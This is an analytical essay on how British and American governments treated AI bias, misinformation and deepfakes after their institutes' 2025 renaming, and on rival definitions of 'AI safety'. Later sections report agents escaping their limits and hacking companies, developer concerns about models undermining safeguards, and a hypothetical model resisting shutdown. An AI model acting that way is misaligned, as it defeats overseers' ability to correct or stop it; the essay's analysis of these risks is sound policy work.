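Both governments removed bias from their institutes' remits in 2025, but neither stopped dealing with it. In Britain, Peter Kyle told Parliament that other parts of his department were handling it. In the US, Donald Trump made political neutrality a condition for selling language models to the federal government. The institutes kept some of their work on harmful content but described it differently.

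### The Fairness Innovation Challenge

In his letter of 24 February 2025, Kyle named two programmes through which his department was addressing bias: the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. The challenge had opened to applicants on 16 October 2023 and closed that December, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023). The Open University, one of the winners, reported that only four of 75 submissions received funding. The four projects cost just over £465,000 in total and ended in March 2025, the month after Kyle's letter (DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025)). By comparison, the UK institute's grants for systemic safety went up to £200,000 each.

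The teams still produced useful results. Coefficient Systems, a software company, tested whether language models discriminate when they sort job applications. For each of four jobs, its researchers generated eight CVs that differed only in the applicant's name, then had each model rank them 200 times. The models showed racial and gender bias, but the groups they favoured varied by job. One model favoured Black candidates and women for a post in human resources, and Asian candidates and men for one in software engineering. An employer who checked the model on a single job could therefore misjudge its bias in the others.

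King's College London examined Foresight, a model that hospitals were piloting to predict cardiac arrest. On more than 10,000 patient records, it did worse for people with short medical histories, including younger patients. Its training data also under-represented women, because hospitals had been slower to recognise cardiac arrest in them. The team redesigned the model and added clinical guidelines, after which it remained accurate for patients with short records. Clinicians agreed with the new version in about 90 percent of test cases, but this is weaker evidence about the gender gap, since clinicians may themselves be slower to recognise cardiac arrest in women.

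The Open University found varying levels of gender and disability bias in a system that predicts how well students will do. The Alan Turing Institute tested FinBERT, a model that classifies the sentiment of financial news, and found no significant difference in how it treated the Global North and the Global South. But adding a strongly positive sentence or a large number could easily change the model's classification. DSIT wrote that all four projects had detected "some level of bias", using "bias" loosely enough to include unreliability.

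The department announced no second round when it published these findings in December 2025. AI assurance, the other programme in Kyle's letter, means checking AI systems and giving other people evidence that they work properly, much as an auditor does with accounts. In September 2025 the department promised £11 million for new ways of doing this, far more than the challenge received. But the aim was to develop a market of private checkers, and companies can choose not to use them. The department no longer exists, so Kyle's statement that it was dealing with bias no longer commits anyone in particular to that work.

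### What British regulators can do

Kyle did not mention regulators in the letter, although they have most of the legal power over biased systems. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces the Equality Act, which forbids employers and service providers from discriminating, whether or not they use AI. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, which requires organisations to handle personal data fairly. Both regulators advised the four teams.

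The EHRC's and ICO's own accounts, which DSIT published with the results, suggest that they needed the technical help. The EHRC described the challenge as a chance to "develop our understanding" of bias in AI systems. It plans to concentrate on the areas of greatest risk and to challenge uses of AI that conflict with equality or human rights law. The ICO is continuing its work on automated decisions. Neither mentioned plans to test models itself.

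A regulator also needs evidence before it can act, and bias in AI is hard for victims to see. Coefficient's review of commercial recruitment tools found that many are "black boxes", so a rejected applicant cannot find out how the software ranked her. Companies often lack the data on race or disability that they would need to check their own systems. Adjusting a model in favour of a disadvantaged group also carries legal risk, because it may count as positive discrimination. Sophie Carr, whose firm Bays Consulting worked with Coefficient, saw a "pressing need for standardised oversight". She has a commercial interest in such oversight, since the two companies hope to turn their testing toolkit into a product.

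Harmful content is mainly the responsibility of a third regulator, Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act of 2023. The Act requires online platforms to deal with illegal material, such as sexual abuse images, and to protect children from some legal material. It mostly does not cover false but lawful claims that chatbots make to adults. The UK institute's studies of persuasion and of voters' use of chatbots are therefore among the few official British sources on such claims, although the institute has no power to act on its findings.

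### The instruction to rewrite NIST's framework

The Trump administration dealt with bias and misinformation more directly in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. The plan's section on free speech and American values recommends that NIST revise its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, that federal agencies buy only from developers whose models are objective and free of "top-down ideological bias", and that the US centre test Chinese models for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

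NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) lists being safe, secure, accountable and "fair with their harmful biases managed" among the characteristics of a trustworthy system. The White House wanted NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), the usual American name for programmes that support under-represented groups.

Read literally, the instruction would leave the guidance on harmful bias in place but remove a passage in which NIST asks organisations to prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" when they manage AI risks. That passage concerns the people who do the work, and a bank can test its loan software for racial bias without it. But an editor who read the instruction broadly could cut much more, including the framework's warning that AI may worsen "inequitable" outcomes for individuals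 and communities.

More than a year later, in August 2026, NIST's website still carried the 2023 text, under a notice that described the White House's instruction and promised a revised version. In April 2026, NIST announced on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page that it was planning a companion guide to the framework for power grids and other critical infrastructure, with "Trustworthy AI" in its title.

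Federal purchasing rules also still rely on the framework. In May 2026 the Energy Department told its buyers that AI systems need to comply with it. The White House has made the future of NIST's advice on fairness uncertain but has not yet withdrawn the advice.

### "Woke AI" and federal contracts

On the day the plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. He cited an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. David Sacks, his AI adviser, had said the order was aimed mainly at DEI, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

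The order sets two principles for large language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means that a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it must not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them, so a company could keep a slant if it disclosed it.

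That December, the president's budget director issued detailed rules for carrying out the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeated the neutrality principle almost word for word but left out "such as DEI". It required every seller to provide an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as pairs of matched questions on political topics. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

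These documents cannot prove that a model is neutral, but by requesting them Vought avoided having officials list correct political answers. Axios thought his guidance was closer to the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts than to the order it implemented.

Vought also exempted the development of tests and standards for general use. His guidance therefore does not prevent NIST or the US centre from designing a test for discrimination, though none of the centre's six tasks requires one.

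The wording kept changing as agencies turned the principles into contract terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, published two drafts before its final clause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (Jenner & Block) compares the drafts, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final version.

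| Document | Date | Is DEI named? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | July 2025 | Yes | Models must be truthful and neutral |
| Vought's guidance | December 2025 | No | Contracts must include both principles |
| GSA, first draft | March 2026 | Yes | "Commercial efforts to ensure" compliance |
| Energy Department's clause | May 2026 | No | Neutral answers by default, and tests for several kinds of bias |
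| GSA, second draft | June 2026 | No | Contractors must "ensure" compliance |
| GSA, final clause | September 2026 | The ban on ideological judgements is gone | "Reasonable efforts" to make models factual and objective |

The GSA's retreat between June and September followed more than 75 comments. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft, and that the "unbiased AI principles" were one of the disputed parts. The GSA kept the right to test models for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other qualities, and to suspend a model at any time. Contractors also have seven days to report any change that makes a model's answers materially more biased.

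The clause took effect on 19 October but may change again, because the GSA still has to go through formal rulemaking (Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). A day later the Pentagon issued its own contract templates, which keep the principles the GSA had mostly dropped. Harper reports that compliance is mandatory, although each part of the department may adapt the language.

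The Energy Department's version matters most for discrimination. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), which resulted from an order against DEI, requires contractors to test for "ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", which includes unfair treatment of demographic groups. Officials must also consider a system's effects on civil rights before buying it. The department calls responsible AI a "paramount concern", fourteen months after NIST removed "responsible AI" from the agreement with its research partners.

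This protection is narrow. The department exempted the contracts under which outside organisations run its laboratories, at least for now. The policy as a whole covers only government purchases, so it doesn't directly help someone rejected by a private employer's software.

### Content harms under new names

Outside federal purchasing, both governments kept some content harms on their agenda by describing them differently.

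| Harm | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Left to grants, assurance and regulators | Dropped from the US centre's mission; some tests required in federal contracts |
| Misinformation | Studied by the UK institute as persuasion | Marked for removal from NIST's framework; studied as foreign influence |
| Deepfakes | Studied by the UK institute as a tool for fraud | Labelling and tracing dropped from NIST's agreement; interest in courtroom evidence |
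| Sexual abuse images | Studied by the UK institute as a crime | Handled through criminal law and duties on platforms |
| Political slant | Outside the UK institute's remit | A condition in federal purchasing |

Kyle listed child sexual abuse with chemical weapons and cyberattacks among "serious AI risks with security implications". The Register, a technology news site, mocked his choice of risks. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes the site's summary, which began "Enjoy your biased, racist AI" and told readers only to avoid using it for terrorism or sex crimes. The summary was an unkind but fairly accurate description of the UK institute's new remit. It was unfair to the government as a whole, since discrimination remained illegal.

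Treating abuse images as a crime lets the UK institute's researchers work with the Home Office, and nobody seriously argues that such images are protected opinion. American politicians reached similar agreement on sexual deepfakes. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. For other deepfakes, the Action Plan suggested that NIST develop guidance on detecting fake evidence in court.

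The US government's treatment of misinformation could depend on who produced it. The White House's AI Action Plan called for removing the word from NIST's framework, and the same part of the plan asked the US centre to examine political content in Chinese models' output. In its DeepSeek evaluation two months later, the centre also tested American models for Chinese state narratives. Its staff were therefore already measuring political falsehoods in American products, but only those that served Beijing.

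In each of these cases, officials could point to a wrongdoer, whether an abuser, a fraudster or a foreign government. Harms with no wrongdoer were more likely to be dropped. For example, nobody at the hospitals piloting Foresight meant to give women worse care, and neither a police force nor an intelligence agency would have looked for the problem.

### Should a government laboratory test for bias?

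Critics of the British decision argue that people harmed by biased systems lost a public body with the expertise to test those systems. A rejected job applicant cannot run thousands of CVs through a model, but the UK institute has the specialists to do so and often sees new models before release. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned at the time that neglecting these harms could turn the public against AI. Thian reports that commenters on the UK institute's LinkedIn page objected that AI safety also covers bias, transparency and responsible use.

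The evidence supports the critics' claim that such a tester is needed, but it gives much less support to their claim that one was lost. The UK institute described a case study of bias in language models in its February 2024 progress report, but none of its later posts announced another, so the public lost a possible service more than an established one. Nobody in Britain has a standing duty to repeat Coefficient's experiment. Its researchers compared nine language models in a project that ended in March 2025. Developers have since replaced most models of that period, so an employer choosing one in late 2026 learns little from the results.

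A central laboratory would also miss many problems. The bias in Foresight came from particular hospital records, and tests of general-purpose models would not have revealed it. Sector regulators and the organisations that use such systems are better placed to find problems like this, which supports Kyle's decision to divide the work.

Kyle also argued that unelected scientists should not decide what counts as bias. The Open University's project gives this argument some support, because its researchers had to choose a definition of fairness before they could measure anything. They used both "statistical parity", which compares how often a system gives each group a certain result, and "equal opportunity", which compares how often it correctly identifies the people in each group who should get that result.

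These definitions can conflict. Suppose 40% of disabled students on a course will fail without help, compared with 20% of other students. A perfect warning system flags exactly those students. It meets equal opportunity because it misses nobody in either group, but it violates statistical parity because it flags disabled students at twice the rate. Equalising the rates would mean missing some students who need help or flagging some who do not. A university cannot determine from data which definition it ought to prefer.

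But a laboratory can report both figures and leave the choice to others. The CV experiment requires even less judgement, because few people would call the result fair under any definition if a model consistently ranked one group lower when applicants differed only in name.

The claim that regulators already have the necessary powers is legally correct. But it would fully answer the critics only if regulators also had a steady supply of tests, and their role in the challenge suggests that they were still learning how to assess these systems. Having scientists do the measuring and regulators make the decisions would meet Kyle's objection while still getting the measuring done.

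This argument is weaker coming from the Trump administration than from Kyle. The administration accused its predecessors of using safety rules to control speech, yet the GSA's clause allows officials, who are unelected just like the scientists at NIST, to test a chatbot for unsolicited ideological content and suspend its use.

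## The dispute over what "safety" should mean

Specialists did not agree on what "safety" meant when the two governments removed it from the institutes' names. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), which appeared two weeks after Peter Kyle renamed the UK institute, found that experts agreed "AI security" meant protecting models from hacking, data theft and tampering, but disagreed about "AI safety". Some used it to mean only that a system works reliably, so that a self-driving car stops at a red light, while others included deepfakes, biased decisions and jailbreaks.

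The disagreement stems from four views of what a public body should guard against. System safety engineers want to prevent any serious harm from a system in use. Many AI laboratories and alignment researchers care most about keeping control of very capable models. Civil society groups count fairness and rights as part of safety. The British and American governments now put security first.

### Harm from a system in use

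System safety engineers work on machinery that can kill people when it goes wrong, such as aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) defined safety as they do, as preventing a system from harming its surroundings. Her main point was that a system can do harm while working exactly as its designers intended.

Khlaaf illustrated the difference between system and safety requirements with a self-driving car. Under a system requirement, the car must move into the correct lane before a turn. Under a safety requirement, it must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another driver accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could reach the right lane every time and still break the safety requirement. Khlaaf therefore objected to treating alignment as safety. An aligned model does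 what people want, but what they want may hurt somebody else, and good intentions do not prevent unforeseen failures.

Just before the Paris summit, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applied similar reasoning to Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). Dobbe argued that only a whole system, including its users, their training and their work instructions, can be safe or unsafe. A government can use accurate, reliable facial recognition to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but aircraft fly safely with them because crews receive updated measurements and know how to respond to surprises. Dobbe's earlier chapter, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), draws the same lesson from the American engineer Nancy Leveson.

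This view lets people prevent accidents without first building a perfect model, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot with thousands of possible uses. Dobbe concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and suggested simpler models for many critical jobs. Khlaaf proposed that developers state the conditions in which a system is meant to work, then assess the risks of each intended use separately. But she acknowledged that nobody can yet calculate failure rates for these models as engineers do for control equipment. The two institutes often receive a model shortly before its release, when most of its uses are still unknown, so they could carry out only a small part of such an assessment.

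Another question is what this definition leaves out. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) contrasts an "Engineering Conception" of the field with a broader "Safety Conception" and points out that some projects count as AI safety only under the broader one.

### Control of the most capable models

Leading developers publish policies that commit them to extra safeguards once a model reaches a given level of ability. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026), a critical study of these policies, shows how much space they give to models that escape control. OpenAI studies whether a model can and would undermine the safeguards placed on it. Google DeepMind considers models that "might interfere with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut down their operations". California law addresses the same concern by treating certain cases of a model deceiving its developer as critical safety incidents.

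The best argument for giving priority to the danger of losing control of an AI model is that people might not be able to recover from it. If a medical device is faulty, its maker can withdraw it and a court can compensate the patients, but both remedies assume that people still control the device. If a model could prevent people from correcting it, they would lose the usual chance to learn from a first failure. Even a small probability of this may therefore deserve more effort than a common harm that people can repair.

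The evidence for potentially catastrophic AI risks is now stronger, but for years critics could reply that it was thin. NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024), a report by the committee that advises the US president on AI, described it as "for now, largely speculative". Millar's September blog post *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (2026) lists what had happened by then. Two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Google disclosed that its Gemini models had unknowingly hacked three companies in May. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress because AI "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

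These incidents are evidence that agents can escape their limits, but not that an agent could permanently take over. In remarks collected by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf told Bloomberg that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped OpenAI's agents well before they reached Hugging Face's data, and told CNN that claims about extinction must be open to disproof. She had also complained to the New York Times that AI companies often ignore the safety and security practices of other industries, according to the institute.

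She may well be right about that breach, but an engineer building a barrier needs to know what it must withstand. A laboratory that expects its agents to search for gaps will build differently from one that expects only random faults, so studying how the models behave is still useful even with better containment.

### Fairness and rights

Civil society groups such as Full Fact and the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the UK institute to keep bias within its remit. The fullest official statement of their view came from a US advisory committee, NAIAC, which wrote in a May 2024 report that "AI safety is expansive" and must cover known harms such as discrimination as well as chemical, biological and nuclear catastrophe. It urged the US centre to study simple automated decision systems as well as frontier models. The committee's members included executives from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia and a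 co-founder of Anthropic, so support for this view in 2024 extended beyond campaigners.

The committee's example of a self-driving car that fails to recognise people with darker skin as pedestrians is more persuasive than its general statements. The car is biased, and it may run them over, so the same fault would concern both an accident investigator and a civil rights lawyer. Anyone who excludes bias from the meaning of safety has to explain why this case should still count. The obvious explanation is that the injury is physical, but that reasoning would also exclude fraud.

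Khlaaf's engineering definition can also cover bias. In her sample risk assessment, a language model that disproportionately harms some groups is a hazard of "critical" severity, with a likelihood between one in a thousand and one in ten. The figures are illustrative, but an engineer would handle bias this way, by estimating how often the harm happens and how bad it is.

Others defended the broad view on practical grounds. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, warned in Axios against sorting problems too neatly into a "bias side" and a "content side". Full Fact's Andrew Dudfield told UKTN (2025) that it was "simply incorrect" not to treat transparency and bias as central to safe AI. He feared that if the government stopped asking what data companies train their models on, the largest internet platforms would decide the matter alone.

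A small laboratory cannot set its priorities from a broad definition of safety alone. NAIAC warned against putting too much weight on any one kind of risk, but a director with a few dozen researchers must favor some risks over others. The committee did offer some guidance, reporting that 86 percent of generative AI evaluations tested what systems could do rather than how they affect people or society. That is a reason to put some money into studying those effects, but it does not prove that this particular laboratory should do the work.

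Transformer's political objection is that Republicans would reject any package that covered bias. That is a reason to leave bias out of a bill, but it is irrelevant to whether a biased system is safe.

### Security as the state's job

Officials still appealed to safety when explaining why they had dropped the word from the institute's name. When UKTN put Full Fact's criticism to Kyle's department, a spokesperson answered that "the first job of any government is keeping its citizens safe". In Parliament, Kyle called national security a "key pillar" of the government's programme and mentioned protection from crime alongside it.

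The case for this view is that only a state can do some of the work. A university can study bias and a company can check whether its chatbot gives bad medical advice, but neither has secret knowledge about nerve agents or the power to arrest people. If a government has few AI specialists, it makes sense to use them where nobody else can do the work. This focus also lets officials avoid some moral disputes, since hardly anyone defends terrorism or fraud. The argument supports the American version less well, because the US centre's tasks also include comparing rivals' progress and resisting foreign regulation, which are matters of economic competition.

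Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) noted that each harm on the British list of priorities had "a clear perpetrator". The campaign group compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. This went too far as a description of the UK institute, because Kyle had included loss of control in his Munich speech, but it was a fair warning about the press release.

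The group still thought the name mattered little, as long as the American body studied technical faults as well as misuse. Brad Carson of ARI held the same view. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quotes him as saying that the name may change but "the work needs to go on", because nobody can be secure while AI is unsafe.

### Had "safety" already lost its meaning?

Khlaaf, who wrote the AI Now Institute's statement on the British renaming, welcomed signs that the renamed institute might investigate the weaknesses of frontier models in military use, and she did not defend the old name. Besides warning about superficial testing, she argued that rushing these models into defence could undermine national security, so she was criticising the government by the standard it had just adopted.

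Two months later, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) made a longer argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accusing AI companies and like-minded researchers of "safety revisionism". They said the technology industry had made the word "safety" meaningless before politicians dropped it.

They began with how engineers traditionally decide that something is safe enough. Society first decides, through legislatures and regulators, how much risk it will accept, and engineers then show that a particular system in a particular setting stays below that level. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the American atomic bomb project, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he compared to the risks of everyday life. Even people who disputed his number could check a power station against it.

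According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI developers borrowed terms from safety engineering without the numbers that go with them. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use. Developers have used the term for claims such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or stating what probability they would accept. Once "safety" no longer referred to a measurable limit, it was easy to dismiss as anxiety. JD Vance did so in Paris when he contrasted "hand-wringing about safety" with building reliable power plants, although power plants are reliable in large part because of safety engineering.

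The criticism of the borrowed terms is persuasive. The UK institute's refusal to call any model safe was more honest than a vague claim of safety, but it left developers with no public limit to meet.

This looseness explains less of the political attack on the word. Republicans in Congress complained mainly that Biden officials had extended safety testing to discrimination and misinformation. Khlaaf's own definition includes biased output as a hazard, so a return to engineering usage would probably not have reassured the Republicans. The companies may have made "safety" easier to mock, but much of the hostility was about censorship, which had little to do with the companies' policies on catastrophic risk.

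On this account, the British renaming changed little. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise the AI Security Institute for testing general capabilities, which it also did as the AI Safety Institute. They want to know whether a model is fit for a particular military task, and a score on general questions cannot establish that.

### How researchers separate the two words

Some computer scientists responded to the confusion by proposing stricter definitions. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by whether harm is intentional, as engineers often do.

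They explain the difference with a message m that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, CRC(m), which Bob can recalculate to see whether the message arrived intact. The checksum can't reveal tampering by Eve, who changes the message on purpose and attaches a new checksum to match. To detect that, Alice needs a code, MAC(m, k), that nobody can compute without a secret key k. The two methods look alike, but the checksum is reliable only when errors are accidental.

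Lin and colleagues place bias, misaligned goals, power-seeking and emergency shutdown mechanisms under safety. By their definitions, loss of control is a safety problem unless an attacker causes it. They place jailbreaks and other deliberate misuse under security.

*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) begins with the renaming of the UK institute, which is awkward to describe in Chinese because *anquan* means both safety and security. Zhao distinguishes the two with a test from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby: safety concerns harm a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm the surroundings do to the system. A model that escapes control harms the world outside it, so this test also puts loss of control under safety.

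Misuse, such as a criminal using a chatbot for fraud, is a security matter under the intent test but a safety matter under the direction test. The British government's working definitions of 2023 followed the direction test, but Kyle's examples in 2025 followed the intent test. The institute could therefore replace "safety" with "security" in its name while its researchers went on testing the same models for the same abilities.

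Zhao sees the distinction between safety and security as practical. A carmaker might argue that its vehicle is safe in every hazardous situation its engineers have identified, but an attacker could then get past the signature check on a software update and change how the car's sensors recognise obstacles. Reviewers who use one word for both safety and security may recheck the list of hazards and never ask how the company protects its updates. Zhao wants Chinese engineers to keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word associated with guarding and protection, for security.

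For Singhal, safety means that society tolerates the risk that remains, while security means that nothing crosses a boundary the system's owner has drawn. A gun in a locked cabinet is secure, but a safe society also needs laws, training and habits that stop people from shooting one another. Because AI companies write the rules for their own models and then watch for violations, Singhal classes most of what they call safety as security, including their work on loss of control.

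Singhal and Lin et al. can both be right because they classify problems differently. Lin et al. go by the source of the danger, and a model with misaligned goals is not an outside attacker. Singhal goes by the remedy, which is currently mostly monitoring models and restricting their access to tools. A body with "security" in its name can reasonably do that work, but many people will assume from the name that the danger comes from an attacker.

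Legal and technical writers have also read the renamings as a retreat. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) states that both bodies "now focus only on security risks", but the UK institute's research on emotional reliance contradicts this. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) acknowledges that each change had its own cause, but describes a common movement away from checking for catastrophic risk before release as "the dominant public frame". The titles of the international summits support this view, having changed from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. However, both institutes continued to test models before release, which is evidence against it.

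### Five incidents

The definitions are easier to judge when applied to particular cases. Suppose five incidents each involve an advanced general-purpose model. A hiring tool marks down women. A chatbot helps a criminal write messages for a fraud. An agent deletes hospital records by mistake. A model resists an operator's attempt to shut it down. A foreign model repeats its government's propaganda to users abroad.

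The table classifies each incident by intent and compares it with what officials said the institutes were for. It does not cover what the institutes' staff later chose to study.

| Incident | Safety or security, by intent | UK, 2023 | UK, 2025 | US, 2024 | US, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Safety | Yes | No | Yes, as a risk to individual rights | No |
| Chatbot aiding fraud | Security | Yes, as deliberate harm | Yes, by name | Yes, as misuse | Only if it threatens national security |
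| Accidental deletion of hospital records | Safety | Yes by definition, but in none of the test areas | Doubtful | Yes, as a risk to public safety | Doubtful |
| Model resisting shutdown | Safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permitted, but not named |
| Foreign model repeating propaganda | Security if its makers intended it | Yes, as disinformation | Unclear | Not named | Yes, by name |

The hiring tool and the propaganda swap positions in the American columns. Neither incident has to involve a weapon or a break-in, so the technical meaning of security does not easily explain the swap. The swap reflects whom the administration considers an adversary.

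The UK's position on propaganda is less clear. Kyle had ruled out work on freedom of speech, but the UK institute's later studies of persuasion suggest that its staff could examine how a foreign chatbot influences people without deciding which opinions the chatbot may express.

A model that resists shutdown falls within the remits of both institutes before and after their renaming, though only loosely within the American institute's 2025 remit. Fraud falls within the British institute's remit under either name, but in the US it is mainly a matter for the police and consumer protection agencies.

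Neither country's officials mentioned anything like the deleted records. The British definition of 2023 included accidental harm, but the planned tests were for dangerous abilities, such as deceiving an operator. An agent whose job includes deleting files can delete the wrong one without any dangerous ability. The plans therefore left out this kind of accident even before the renaming, though a body named for security has less reason to test for it.

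### The deleted hospital records

Suppose the hospital asks its agent to merge duplicate patient files. The agent mistakes two patients with the same name and date of birth for one person and deletes a file that records a serious allergy to penicillin. A security team looking for an intruder would find none, because the agent used its own valid account. Testing whether the model can build weapons or attack networks would not have revealed the problem either, and good results on tests of useful abilities might have led the hospital to give the agent more access.

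A safety engineer would ask how often the mistake happens, how bad it is and what keeps it from harming the patient. Suppose the agent wrongly deletes one file in every 1,000 merges, and the hospital carries out 1,000 merges a day. The hospital loses about one file a day. It then starts storing copies that the agent cannot reach, and staff can restore a deleted file 999 times out of 1,000. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the hospital will permanently lose, on average, about one file every 1,000 days.

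The agent is no more reliable than before, which illustrates Dobbe's point that a safe system can contain unreliable parts. The hospital still has to notice the missing file before a doctor prescribes penicillin. The calculation fails if the agent can delete the copies, because one mistake could then destroy both the file and its copies.

Defenders of a narrow institute can reply that ordinary law already deals with this. British data protection law requires hospitals to protect personal data against accidental loss, and counts accidental destruction as a possible breach of security. American health privacy rules require hospitals to keep retrievable copies of electronic records. As Singhal notes, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. The EU's AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems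 to have competent people oversee them.

System safety engineers have given this reply some of its best support. If safety depends on how people use a system, a hospital regulator can judge it better than a laboratory that tests general-purpose models. Khlaaf compares the problem with aviation, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than certifying a "generic" vehicle for every purpose.

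Regulators usually see one hospital at a time, and often only after something has gone wrong, but a fault in a widely used model can reach every customer at once. Singhal compares this to what engineers call common-mode failure, in which supposedly separate backups share the same defect. A hospital can copy its files, but it can't easily learn before an upgrade whether the new model deletes more of them than the old one.

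Dobbe argues that developers are responsible for preventing malfunctions they can foresee, and that ordinary users cannot be expected to spot them. If developers are not held responsible, the clerk who typed "merge duplicates" may take the blame for a fault she could neither see nor correct. Researchers call this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

The reply therefore works well for deciding how much risk a hospital may take and who pays for an accident, but less well for finding a fault before thousands of hospitals install the software. An institute with early access to models could run the merging task on invented records, count the wrong deletions and give regulators the figure. The test would require no secret knowledge or political judgement.

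The US centre's October 2026 security guidance comes close to addressing the subject, since deleting the wrong patient's file would probably count as a "control incident" under it. If a hospital restricted the agent's access, as the guidance advises, it might still lose a file when the agent merged two patients' records, but the agent could not access the backup.
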